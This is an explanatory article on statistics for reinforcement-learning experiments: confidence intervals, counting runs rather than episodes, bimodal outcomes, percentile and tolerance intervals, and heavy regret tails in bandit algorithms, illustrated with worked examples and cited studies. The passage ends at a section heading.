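# Reporting Reinforcement-Learning Experiments Across Random Seeds: Confidence Intervals, Bimodal Results and the Choice of a Penalty Weight

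## What is being measured when a method is run many times

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, and its final performance depends heavily on chance. Researchers therefore train the same method several times from different random starts and report the average result with a margin of error. That average can hide large differences between runs. In a constructed example, two methods are each trained 30 times, and higher scores are better. Method A averages 58 and Method B averages 60, so they would look nearly equal in a results table. Every run of Method B finishes between 45 and 75, but Method A finishes at 90 in 18 runs and fails outright in the other 12, finishing at 10. Whether the two methods are about equally good depends on what those 30 runs measure.

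### Reward, regret and penalty weights

In reinforcement learning, the learner is a program called an agent. It observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Everything outside the agent is the environment, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot body. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and learning adjusts the network's numerical weights so that rewarding actions become more likely.

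Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one trip through the maze. The return of an episode is the total of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small maze in which the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, an agent that needs about 17 steps earns a return of roughly 0.84, and one that wanders for 200 steps earns about 0.13.

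A bandit problem is a stripped-down version of the same situation, with a name that comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent chooses again and again among a few options, each of which pays out at random around an average the agent does not know. Nothing it chooses now affects what is on offer later. The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If the best option pays μ* on average, the regret over n rounds is

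regret = n × μ* − expected total reward collected.

Suppose one option pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.5. An agent that stays on the worse option for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100, while an agent that soon finds the better one stops adding to its regret. Lower values on a regret plot are therefore better.

Designers often want an agent to do a task and also to avoid something along the way, such as collisions or wasted energy. A common approach is to charge the unwanted behaviour against the reward during training:

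trained reward = task reward − λ × unwanted behaviour

The factor λ is the penalty weight. If a delivery robot earns 10 for a parcel and has three collisions on the way, the trip is worth 7 at λ = 1 and −5 at λ = 5. In the second case, the robot would do better to stay in the depot and collect 0, so changing λ can change which behaviour is best. It also changes the units, because 7 and −5 describe the same trip. Runs with different penalty weights therefore need a common score that does not depend on λ, such as parcels delivered or collisions per trip.

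### Agents, algorithms and configurations

People say "the algorithm scored 58" when they mean that some agents did. Patterson and colleagues explain the difference between an algorithm and an agent by comparing them to a subspecies of rat and a single rat. A researcher puts a rat in a maze with cheese at the end and records its time and wrong turns. The researcher has little interest in that particular rat and runs several to learn about the subspecies.

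An algorithm is a process that produces agents. It specifies how an agent starts out and how it learns from what it observes. Most algorithms leave some settings open, such as the size of each learning step. When the experimenter fixes every setting, including the penalty weight, the result is a configuration. The open algorithm is like a species, *Rattus norvegicus*, and a configuration is like a subspecies, such as the common lab rat. A run is one complete training of one agent from a fresh random start, and its score is the single number the experimenter uses to judge it. Thirty runs at one penalty weight are therefore evidence about one configuration, not about how the same algorithm would behave at another weight.

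Patterson and colleagues attribute the differences between agents trained with the same configuration to nature and nurture. The agents start with different random network weights, so they differ before training begins. Their experience then differs because the environment may behave randomly and because agents have to explore, usually by picking some actions at random. Each agent also generates its own training data, so one that happens to reach the goal early has a reward to learn from, while another may go thousands of steps without a reward and learn little. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with one configuration on their simple maze, the best and the worst were far apart. They presented this result alongside data from ten real rats in a water maze, which also varied widely.

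A computer draws its random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the seed is the number that sets where the sequence starts. In one experiment with small grid mazes, reported in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), the training seed determined the initial weights, the order in which the agent visited the training mazes, and the random draws behind its choice of actions. Rerunning three seeds for each of two network designs reproduced all six sets of final weights bit for bit.

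*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training agents in the robot simulator Gazebo, trained an agent to hover five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. The five same-seed learning curves coincided, while the other five spread widely even though the environment's own seed, the settings and the hardware stayed the same throughout. The learner's randomness was enough by itself to cause this spread.

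A seed's value is only a label that lets somebody else recreate a run. A seed that gives a good result, such as 42, is not thereby a good seed for another task or another version of the code, so choosing the best-looking seeds for a report amounts to reporting luck.

### The sample, and what counts as one observation

Statisticians separate a population, the whole collection one wants to know about, from a sample, the part one has seen. For a configuration, the population is every run it could produce, and the experimenter sees a handful. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, put this formally. The performance of an algorithm is a random variable X, each run yields one value x of it, and N runs form a sample. The population has a true mean μ and a true standard deviation σ, a measure of how far individual runs typically fall from the mean. Both are unknown, and the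 sample supplies estimates:

x̄ = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N  and  s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1) ]

The population has other properties, such as the share of runs that fail, and the mean may not be the most informative. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to predict the return from each action, on a task where an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents finished around −450 and a smaller group around −250.

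A small sample can also understate how much results vary between runs. *CRAX* (2026) presents a set of test tasks for agents that must respect safety limits, and reports results from 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the margin of error was wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more.

Each training run gives one observation of the training method, however many episodes are used to test the resulting agent. Testing usually takes many episodes because an agent's results vary by chance from one to the next. In their worked example, Colas and colleagues average 100 test episodes into a single score for each run. Thirty runs tested this way yield 3,000 episode results but only 30 observations of the method, because training started afresh only 30 times. For example, an agent that never learned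 to leave the first room of a maze will fail all 100 of its tests. The first failure is evidence about the method, but the other 99 only confirm what this agent is like and add no evidence about how often training produces such agents.

Counting episodes instead of runs can make a result look more precise than it is. The standard error, the usual measure of how precisely a sample pins down a mean, is s/√n. Using n = 3,000 episodes instead of n = 30 runs divides it by a further 10, so if the episodes within each run all come out alike, the stated margin of error is ten times too small. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the case of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run of a network and claims a sample of a million. The student actually has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Krishnamachari recommends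 reducing each run to one number, then doing the statistics on those numbers.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication and have long tried to prevent it. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that an experimenter can randomly assign to a treatment. Taking two blood samples from each of twenty rats therefore still gives a sample size of twenty. In reinforcement learning, the treatment is the configuration, which the experimenter assigns to a run, and the episodes inherit it from the run. Pseudoreplication persists in biology even though researchers know about it. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined a random sample of published studies that treated parent animals and measured the offspring, a design for which regulators give clear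 guidance on what to count. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and a correct count in 22%, while the rest gave too little information to tell.

*Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they act or abstain, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on the reasoning. It compared two ways of rewarding the models, with three runs of each. Rewarding accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while rewarding faithfulness gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. All six effects were statistically significant when tested within their own runs, yet one of the accuracy effects was negative and the other two were positive. A significant result within one run is a finding about one trained model, and the paper warns that conclusions from a single run may reflect noise in training.

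Reveron-Fonseca ran each network design with 30 seeds and tested each run on 64 mazes, which gave 1,920 results per design. The margins of error were correctly calculated from the 30 seeds rather than the 1,920 individual results.

Episodes are the right unit to count when the question is about one particular agent. A company about to install a single trained controller needs to know how reliable that controller is, so it should run more test episodes. In a comparison of methods, extra episodes also make each run's score more precise, but they reduce only the noise from testing and leave the differences that arose in training.

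### How the field came to worry about seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made seeds a common concern. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO, then a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). It was a false positive, because all ten runs used the same configuration.

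That p-value is limited evidence, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some divisions will look lopsided by chance. A single striking split shows that this can happen, but not how often. The result was still damaging because, as Henderson and colleagues pointed out, some papers at the time reported averages over fewer than five runs, and others reported only the best few of a larger number. Colas and colleagues noted the following year that neither the papers in the Henderson review nor the review's own experiments had used more than five seeds. Another response, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), examined the sources of randomness one at a time to see what each contributed.

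Running more seeds gives a better estimate of the mean, but the mean may still describe the results poorly. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari video games, with ten seeds for each combination, and had every trained agent play 100 games. For one algorithm on the game Q*bert, the mean score was about 2,425, which was among the scores the agents got least often. Clary and colleagues asked researchers to report the distribution of scores instead of a single figure.

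Their examples include two kinds of split. On Q*bert, the two clusters appeared within individual agents, with the same trained agent doing well in some games and badly in others. On Space Invaders, they appeared when the researchers pooled the games of all ten agents. Only a split between agents resembles Method A, where the outcomes of training fall into two groups. Clary and colleagues correctly note that playing more games takes far less computation than training more agents, but extra games only give more information about the agents already trained, not about the ones the algorithm might produce next. The paper also reports a mean of 209.3 on the game Breakout with a standard error of 3.2, which seems to have been calculated by mistakenly treating all 1,000 games as independent when there were only ten runs.

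Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two popular algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a standard test, the scores were compatible with a bell curve in only about 32% of cases. Many of the other distributions were skewed, and some had two separate peaks. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed.

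## What a confidence interval shows and what it leaves out

Reinforcement-learning papers usually report a method's mean score with a confidence interval around it. In the constructed 30-run example, the standard formulas give a correct interval for Method A, but none of Method A's runs scored within it.

### From 30 scores to an interval

Method A has 18 runs at 90 and 12 at 10, so its mean is

x̄ = (18 × 90 + 12 × 10) / 30 = 1,740 / 30 = 58.

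For the standard deviation, the 18 good runs are each 32 points above the mean and the 12 bad runs are each 48 points below it:

s = √[ (18 × 32² + 12 × 48²) / 29 ] = √(46,080 / 29) ≈ 39.9

The divisor is 29 instead of 30 because scores lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the population mean, and the smaller divisor corrects for this.

The standard error concerns the mean itself. If somebody repeated the whole 30-run experiment many times, the means would come out a little different each time, perhaps 55, then 61, then 57. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of those means:

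s / √n = 39.9 / √30 ≈ 7.28

A confidence interval extends a certain number of standard errors either side of the mean. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so 1.96 would be the right multiplier if the experimenter knew the true standard deviation. In practice, the experimenter has to estimate it from the same few runs. Student's t distribution allows for this extra uncertainty with a larger multiplier, which Patterson and colleagues give as 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for 1,000. For 30 runs it is 2.045, so the t interval for Method A is

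58 ± 2.045 × 7.28 = 43.1 to 72.9.

Method B has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6. Its standard error is about 1.10, and its t interval is 57.8 to 62.2.

Some researchers still use 1.96 regardless of the number of runs, as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) does. With 30 runs this makes little difference, since Method A's interval would become 43.7 to 72.3. With three runs, the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

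### The bootstrap interval

The t interval assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and Method A's plainly do not. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which uses the 30 observed scores as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws 30 scores at random from the observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It takes the mean of this sample and repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of those means to the 97.5th.

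The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the t interval and then code for the bootstrap, and warns that scores in this field are often skewed. Patterson and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap by default, and the t interval when a plot of the scores looks roughly bell-shaped.

Method A's interval can be calculated without a simulation. Every resample contains some number k of 90s and 30 − k of 10s, so its mean is 10 + 80k/30. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of k are 13 and 23, which give an interval of 44.7 to 71.3, close to the t interval. The uncertainty about Method A's mean comes from the number of successful runs, which is the only thing that varies between resamples.

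### What the 95% refers to

No run of Method A lies inside either interval. The closest runs are the good ones, 17 points above the top of the t interval. Both intervals are still valid because they estimate the mean. The 95% means that if many experimenters each trained 30 runs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean.

This can be checked exactly for a method like A. Suppose every run has a 60% chance of scoring 90 and a 40% chance of scoring 10, which makes the true mean 58. The t interval then contains 58 whenever 13 to 22 of the 30 runs succeed, which happens in 93.5% of experiments. That is close to 95%, even though the assumption of bell-shaped scores is badly wrong, because means of 30 runs form a roughly bell-shaped pattern even when single runs do not. This can fail when runs are few and failures are rare.

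The 95% confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean score, though it is often misread as the range in which 95% of runs fall. Even if Method B's scores follow a bell curve, only about 29% of them, or roughly nine runs out of 30, lie between 57.8 and 62.2. The interval is narrow because averaging cancels much of the variation between runs, and someone who trains Method B only once gets no benefit from that averaging.

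A published result is similar to the constructed one. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites from screenshots. One task was to correct its habit of overlooking a search filter, and the score was the share of test screens on which it clicked correctly. Five training runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The paper gives a mean of 0.53 with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.44 to 0.63, and none of the five scores falls inside that interval.

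That interval is also too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about the training method. Sahu and Pandey resampled 105 individual results (21 screens for each of five runs), but training had started afresh only five times. A t interval based on the five run scores extends from 0.05 to 1.02. A share cannot exceed 1, so the upper end is another sign that five scores this scattered give a very imprecise estimate of the mean.

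Sahu and Pandey warn against summarising such results by a mean and standard deviation. On the hardest of their tasks, ten repeated runs appeared to form two clusters, and they estimated that a run had about a 30% chance of falling in the failing one. The evidence for two clusters is suggestive at best, since it comes from ten runs on one task and their statistical test gave p = 0.07.

### What changes with more runs

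More runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, but they do not make the method more reliable. The standard error has √n in its denominator, so four times as many runs make it about half as large. If Method A kept failing 40% of the time, its t interval would narrow from 43.1–72.9 at 30 runs to 50.9–65.1 at 120 and 56.6–59.4 at 3,000. The standard deviation would stay at about 39, and 1,200 of the 3,000 runs would have failed.

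In *CRAX*, the half-width of the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The training method stayed the same, so the intervals narrowed because of the added seeds rather than any improvement in the agents.

For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood call it a misuse to report a confidence interval or standard error as a measure of variation between runs. A shaded band on a plot may show the standard deviation, the standard error or a confidence interval, and readers cannot tell which if the caption says only "shaded area shows variability". For Method A, the standard deviation is more than five times the standard error.

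*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* correctly states that the standard deviation and the confidence interval serve different purposes, and it treats the interval as the better way to judge whether a difference in performance is reliable. That is reasonable for a difference between two means, but someone who wants to know whether the next training run will work needs a description of individual runs.

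Patterson and colleagues provided an earlier demonstration by training 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, which is far more runs than most researchers can manage. Every agent used the same step size and trained for 100,000 steps, and its score was its performance at the end. The scores fell into two groups, around −450 and −250, with a mean of −425. If one ignores the variation within each group, these figures imply that about one agent in eight was in the better group and that the 95% interval for the mean extends only about 4 points either side. The experiment therefore estimates the mean very precisely, but the mean lies between the two peaks.

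### The standard-deviation band

The standard deviation does describe individual runs, but *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* criticises the habit, across the sciences, of reporting results as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. It explains that readers picture a bell curve, where about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

For Method B, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 54 to 66, which is a fair description of a typical run. For Method A, the range is 18.1 to 97.9, which includes all 18 good runs and none of the 12 failures. A reader who relied on this range would expect a poor run to score about 18 and a very good one about 98, but the failures score 10 and no run exceeds 90.

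The same thing happens in any sharply split result where failures are the minority. Suppose a share p of runs reaches a high score and the rest finish d points lower. The mean is then pd above the low score, and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). The failures fall outside the band whenever

p > √(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p > ½.

The size of the gap, d, between successful and failed runs does not affect whether the band includes the failures. Even a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean excludes them if they make up less than a fifth of the runs. For example, a method that scores 90 in 90% of its runs and 10 in the rest has a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 24, so its two-standard-deviation band runs from 34 to 130 and excludes the runs that scored 10.

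In Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum task, the 30% of PPO runs that failed cluster around a score of 0, below the one-standard-deviation band. This is expected from the formula, since with p = 0.7 the failures are 0.70d below the mean and the lower edge of the band is only 0.46d below it. On another task, the scores had a single peak and a long tail, and much of the tail fell outside the band.

Such shapes are common, since only about 32% of the sets of scores in their survey were compatible with a bell curve. The usual reading of a standard deviation was therefore doubtful in about two-thirds of cases, and the remaining sets were not proven to be bell-shaped. They drew 11 of their tasks from one standard collection and 48 from another, and scored each run by its average return over all of training. An agent that learned late therefore scored worse than one that learned early, even if both ended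 up equally good.

A reader who has only a published table can sometimes spot the problem. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* describes a "95% range check", in which the reader subtracts two standard deviations from the mean and sees whether the result is a possible score. For Method A the result is −21.7, so if scores cannot be negative, they cannot follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Adding two standard deviations checks the upper end in the same way. The method with 10% failures passes the lower check, with a result of 34, but fails the upper one if the maximum score is 100.

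Readers can't make this check when a table gives only means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) noted that tables in the field often omit standard deviations, and that even means and standard deviations together don't fully describe scores whose distribution has several peaks.

### Percentile ranges and tolerance intervals

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a range that requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The experimenter sorts the runs by score and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles, which cut off the lowest and highest 5%. This range is 10 to 90 for Method A and, if Method B's scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 50 to 70 for Method B.

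To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the width of this range by the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, Method A's figure would be 80% and Method B's about 20%. They suggest a benchmark of 5%, the highest value in their supervised-learning experiments, in which networks learned from fixed sets of labelled examples. Four reinforcement-learning algorithms were well above that, with averages over 21 tasks of 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for its predecessor TD-MPC. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 learn a model of the environment and plan with it.

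Those averages leave out 27 of the 48 tasks in the larger collection. On each omitted task, even the 95th-percentile run of at least one algorithm scored under 200 out of 1,000. Tanaka and Mahmood excluded these tasks because runs that all fail tend to have similar scores, which would make a useless algorithm look consistent. A narrow range is therefore a good sign only if the scores are high.

The percentile range also describes only the runs already trained. With 30 runs, 5% is one and a half runs, so each end of the range depends on one or two results. A tolerance interval accounts for future runs too. At a stated confidence level, it contains at least a stated percentage of all the runs that the configuration could produce.

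The simplest tolerance interval goes from the lowest observed score to the highest. De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Mean-Tilted Intervals*, use the exact formula for how much confidence it deserves. With n runs, the confidence that this range covers at least a share c of the population is

1 − n(1 − c)cⁿ⁻¹ − cⁿ.

With 30 runs, the confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest result covers at least 90% of future runs is 1 − 0.141 − 0.042, or about 82%. Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs for a share of 90%, 93 runs for 95% and 473 runs for 99%. With only 30 runs, the share covered at 95% confidence is at least about 85%.

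The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. Each run has a percentile, which is the percentage of the population that scores lower. That percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, whether the scores form a bell curve or a lopsided distribution. The share of the population between the lowest and highest runs therefore depends only on the number of runs. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) traces this result to work by Wilks, and by Scheffé and Tukey, in the 1940s.

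Many of Method A's runs have exactly the same score. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that tied scores can only raise the chance of covering the stated share, so the 82% is a minimum for Method A.

More importantly, the runs must be a fair sample. McVittie and colleagues simulated medical studies in which patients who survived longer were more likely to enter the sample. The standard sample-size formula recommended too few patients in almost every case. A researcher who quietly drops crashed runs or restarts unpromising ones creates a similar problem, and no formula can correct it using only the remaining runs.

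With enough runs, a tolerance interval can also leave out some of the extreme ones. Patterson and colleagues start from the two percentiles that enclose the desired share and widen the interval to allow for the limited sample. They used 50 DQN runs on Mountain Car to draw intervals for 90% and for 70% of agents. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used their method to study how often an agent should learn again from stored experience. With more replay, the intervals were narrower and the worst runs improved, which a comparison of means would not have shown.

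Tanaka and Mahmood accept that tolerance intervals are more rigorous, but prefer the plain percentile range because it is easier to understand. That is a reasonable choice with their 100 runs, but the difference between the two methods is large with 30. Dropping the highest and lowest of 30 scores gives roughly the 5th-to-95th percentile range, which has only about a 35% chance of covering at least 90% of future runs when no scores are tied.

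The table collects the results for the constructed example. Method B's bootstrap interval and percentile range assume bell-shaped scores.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | As runs are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 39.9 | 6 | settles at its true value |
| Standard error | 7.28 | 1.10 | shrinks towards 0 |
| 95% t interval for the mean | 43.1 to 72.9 | 57.8 to 62.2 | closes in on the true mean |
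| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | 44.7 to 71.3 | about 57.9 to 62.1 | closes in on the true mean |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 18.1 to 97.9 | 54 to 66 | settles at its true value |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 10 to 90 | about 50 to 70 | settles at its true value |
| Lowest to highest run | 10 to 90 | within 45 to 75 | can only widen |

A tolerance interval that covers a fixed share of runs, such as 90%, is wide when there are few runs and narrows toward the true percentile range as more are added. Like the standard deviation, it does not shrink to zero.

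For Method A, the percentile range and the tolerance interval both include the failures, which is a clear improvement on the standard-deviation band. But a single unbroken range cannot show that the middle is empty, since 10 to 90 would also be the right range for a method whose runs were scattered evenly between those two scores. De Leon and colleagues left distributions with several peaks out of their tests because none of the methods they compared could find separate groups.

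### Averaged learning curves

The same problem arises in plots of learning over time. These plots usually show the mean of all runs at each time step as a curve with a shaded band around it.

Suppose that each of Method A's successful runs stays at 10 until the agent discovers how to do the task, then jumps straight to 90. If the discoveries are spread evenly over training, the averaged curve climbs steadily from 10 to 58. Its height reflects how many agents have made the discovery so far. A reader who sees only the average could mistake the climb for slow learning within each run and conclude that more training would probably help.

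In Tanaka and Mahmood's plot for PPO on the pendulum task, neither the mean curve nor the edges of the shaded band follow any actual run. Replacing the standard deviation with percentiles at each time step does not entirely solve this problem, because the run at the 5th percentile early in training may be a different one from the run at the 5th percentile later. The lower edge of the band can therefore be made up of parts of several runs.

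Tanaka and Mahmood rank complete runs instead. They draw every learning curve faintly, then highlight the runs whose overall scores are at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For Method A, the highlighted curves would be one flat failure and two successes, each with a sudden jump. The faint curves would show roughly how many runs failed. Tanaka and Mahmood found the plots readable even with 100 runs. They also considered the functional boxplot, an established method that ranks whole curves by how close they are to the centre. It highlights a real run, but its band is built from the highest and lowest values at each time step, so the band can still have a shape that no run followed.

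Patterson and colleagues had earlier suggested plotting the median agent, the one whose score over all of training ranks in the middle. On Mountain Car, its curve fluctuated much more than the mean curve, because averaging had smoothed out each agent's ups and downs. For Method A, however, plotting only the median agent would be misleading. Successful runs outnumber failed ones, so the median run is a success and the plot would show none of the 12 failures. Adding the 5th-percentile run would show a failure, as long as more than about 5% of runs fail.

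### When the mean is the right quantity

The mean is still the right summary when gains and losses add up over many deployments. Suppose a company trains a separate agent for each of 1,000 warehouses, and the score is the money each agent earns. Method A would earn about 58,000 in total and Method B about 60,000. About 400 of Method A's agents would fail, but its total would typically vary by only about 1,240, or 2%, because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out. A confidence interval for the mean would then be the right way to express uncertainty about the expected income per warehouse.

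A company with one warehouse, by contrast, faces a 40% chance of getting an agent that scores 10, with no other warehouses to balance this out. Patterson and colleagues similarly consider it sensible to report only the mean when most of the variation comes from a highly random environment, but not when every agent needs to behave acceptably.

The mean also describes the company's results only if it uses every trained agent, including the failures. If the company can test agents first and retrain the ones that score 10, Method A will eventually give every warehouse an agent that scores 90, after an average of about 1.7 training runs per warehouse.

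## Why runs split into two groups, and how to check that they do

Runs of the same method can split into a good group and a bad one when a small chance event early in training determines which group each run ends up in and nothing later corrects it. The simplest case is a bandit with two options, where the size of each group can be calculated exactly.

### A bandit that commits after a trial period

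Suppose an agent chooses between two options, called arms. One arm's average reward is Δ higher than the other's, and each reward varies around its arm's average with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 1. The agent tries each arm m times, then uses the one with the higher average so far for all the remaining steps.

An average of m rewards has a variance of 1/m, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/m. Across runs, this difference follows a bell curve with mean Δ and standard deviation √(2/m). The agent commits to the wrong arm whenever the difference comes out negative, which has probability

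P(wrong arm) = Φ(−Δ / √(2/m)) = Φ(−Δ√(m/2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

With Δ = 0.2 and m = 25, that probability is Φ(−0.707), or about 0.24. Each pull of the worse arm costs 0.2 on average, so the trial period costs every run 25 × 0.2 = 5. A run that picks the right arm loses nothing more. If training lasts 10,000 steps, a run that picks the wrong arm loses another 0.2 on each of the remaining 9,950 steps, for a total regret of 1,995. The mean regret is

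5 + 0.2398 × 1,990 ≈ 482,

and no run has a regret anywhere near 482. These figures charge each step its average loss. If the experimenter used the rewards actually received, noise would spread each group with a standard deviation of about 100, and the groups would still be about 20 standard deviations apart.

The difference between the averages follows a single bell curve, so the agents' estimates do not fall into two groups. The runs split into two groups because each agent turns that difference into an all-or-nothing choice and then collects no more data on the arm it rejected.

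A longer trial period makes the wrong choice rarer, but the two groups stay far apart. With m = 100, about 8% of runs choose wrongly, and regret is either 20 or 1,980. Mean regret is lowest, at about 73, with around 280 trials of each arm, but about 0.9% of runs still have a regret of 1,944 while the rest have 56. An experimenter who trained 30 agents this way would have roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no failures.

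### Algorithms that keep exploring

Better bandit algorithms never commit completely to one arm. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with few trials, so the algorithm occasionally returns to an arm that looked bad. For the best algorithms of this kind, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T, which is the lowest growth rate that theory allows.

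Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that algorithms optimised in this way still produce very large losses surprisingly often. For most continuous rewards, including bell-shaped ones,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large values of x up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation describes how fast the probability falls rather than its exact value: a loss ten times as large is roughly ten times as rare. Under a bell curve, it would be practically impossible.

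The usual cause resembles the accident in the commit-after-trial bandit. The best arm gives low rewards on its first few trials, so the algorithm ranks it too low and then plays it too rarely to correct the mistake quickly. The algorithm corrects the opposite mistake sooner, because it plays an overrated arm often and soon learns its true average. A loss proportional to T requires only about log T unlucky rewards from the best arm, but about T lucky rewards from an overrated arm. The probability of such a streak falls exponentially with its length, so it falls only as a power of T in the first case, but exponentially in T in the second.

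Most runs of these algorithms do well. With noise of 1, Fan and Glynn give a typical regret of about (2/Δ) log T for long runs, which is 92 for Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000. The scores therefore form one main cluster with a long tail of high-regret runs, rather than the two separate groups seen in the simpler bandit.

More exploration makes the tail lighter but raises regret in ordinary runs. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the probability of a regret above x fall at least as fast as x^−(1+b), so doubling exploration changes the rate from 1/x to 1/x². The tail also depends on the type of reward. If two arms each pay either 1 or nothing, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the tail exponent for a standard optimised algorithm is log 0.4 / log 0.5, or about 1.32. If the best arm's rewards are noisier than the algorithm assumes, even the expected regret can grow as a power of T.

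These results originally covered reward distributions described by a single unknown parameter. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) proves upper bounds on the tail for much broader classes. For rewards that take finitely many values, the upper bound exactly matches the earlier lower bound, so the heavy tail is a property of these algorithms and not a result of loose bounds.

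### How deep reinforcement learning produces splits

An agent in deep reinforcement learning can fail in many more ways. One is early lock-in, where an agent settles into a poor policy that keeps it from discovering a better one. Patterson and colleagues saw this with DQN in Cliff World, where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. A few learned to jump off the cliff immediately, which gave them a large negative reward. An agent that always jumps gets no experience of the path to the goal, so it has little evidence that a better policy exists.

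Sparse rewards can produce a split even without a bad habit. Suppose an untrained agent, moving at random, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the goal in any episode, and the goal gives the only reward. The chance that it never reaches the goal in N episodes is 0.999^N, which is 40% after 916 episodes, the same as Method A's failure rate. The middle of the score range stays nearly empty only if agents learn quickly after their first success. If they learn slowly, those that first reach the goal late will finish training with intermediate scores.

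In other runs, training itself breaks down. DQN trains its network towards targets calculated partly from the network's own predictions, so errors can compound. Patterson and colleagues note that this kind of learning can diverge, and that researchers have proved it always does on certain small problems. A learning curve often helps distinguish this from a failure to explore. An agent that never found the reward has a flat curve, while one that collapsed may have done well earlier.

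*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that feedback can leave a gap in the middle of a distribution. At each of 150 steps, a language model read eight notes chosen at random from a store, used them to answer a question, and added its answer to the store. The store began with ten notes, nine of them false. The model was not trained, so a run here means one sequence of 150 steps, and its score is the share of false notes in the store at the end. In the first 15 runs, that share was either at most 0.31 or at least 0.51.

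The researchers then simulated the same process with a biased coin in place of the model. The coin added false notes at a fixed rate, whatever the store contained. At a rate of 30%, 113 of 300 runs finished with a false share between 0.35 and 0.50, a range that contained none of the 15 real runs. Having only two kinds of note was therefore not enough to split the runs into two groups. The real models repeated the falsehood more often when they read more false notes, so an early lead tended to grow.

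Two runs of the same model, on different topics, show how early this can begin. In both, the model read seven false notes and one true note at the first step. In one run it then wrote the true answer, and 7% of its notes were false at the end. In the other it repeated the falsehood, and 99% were false at the end. Chen and colleagues chose the two most extreme runs out of 44, so the pair illustrates the process rather than a typical difference. They could not satisfactorily explain why the outcome was settled so early. They first suggested that each new note matters less as the store grows, but they calculated that this effect was too weak, because the share of false notes could still have reached either extreme long after the outcome had become predictable.

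### How an average can rise without better successes

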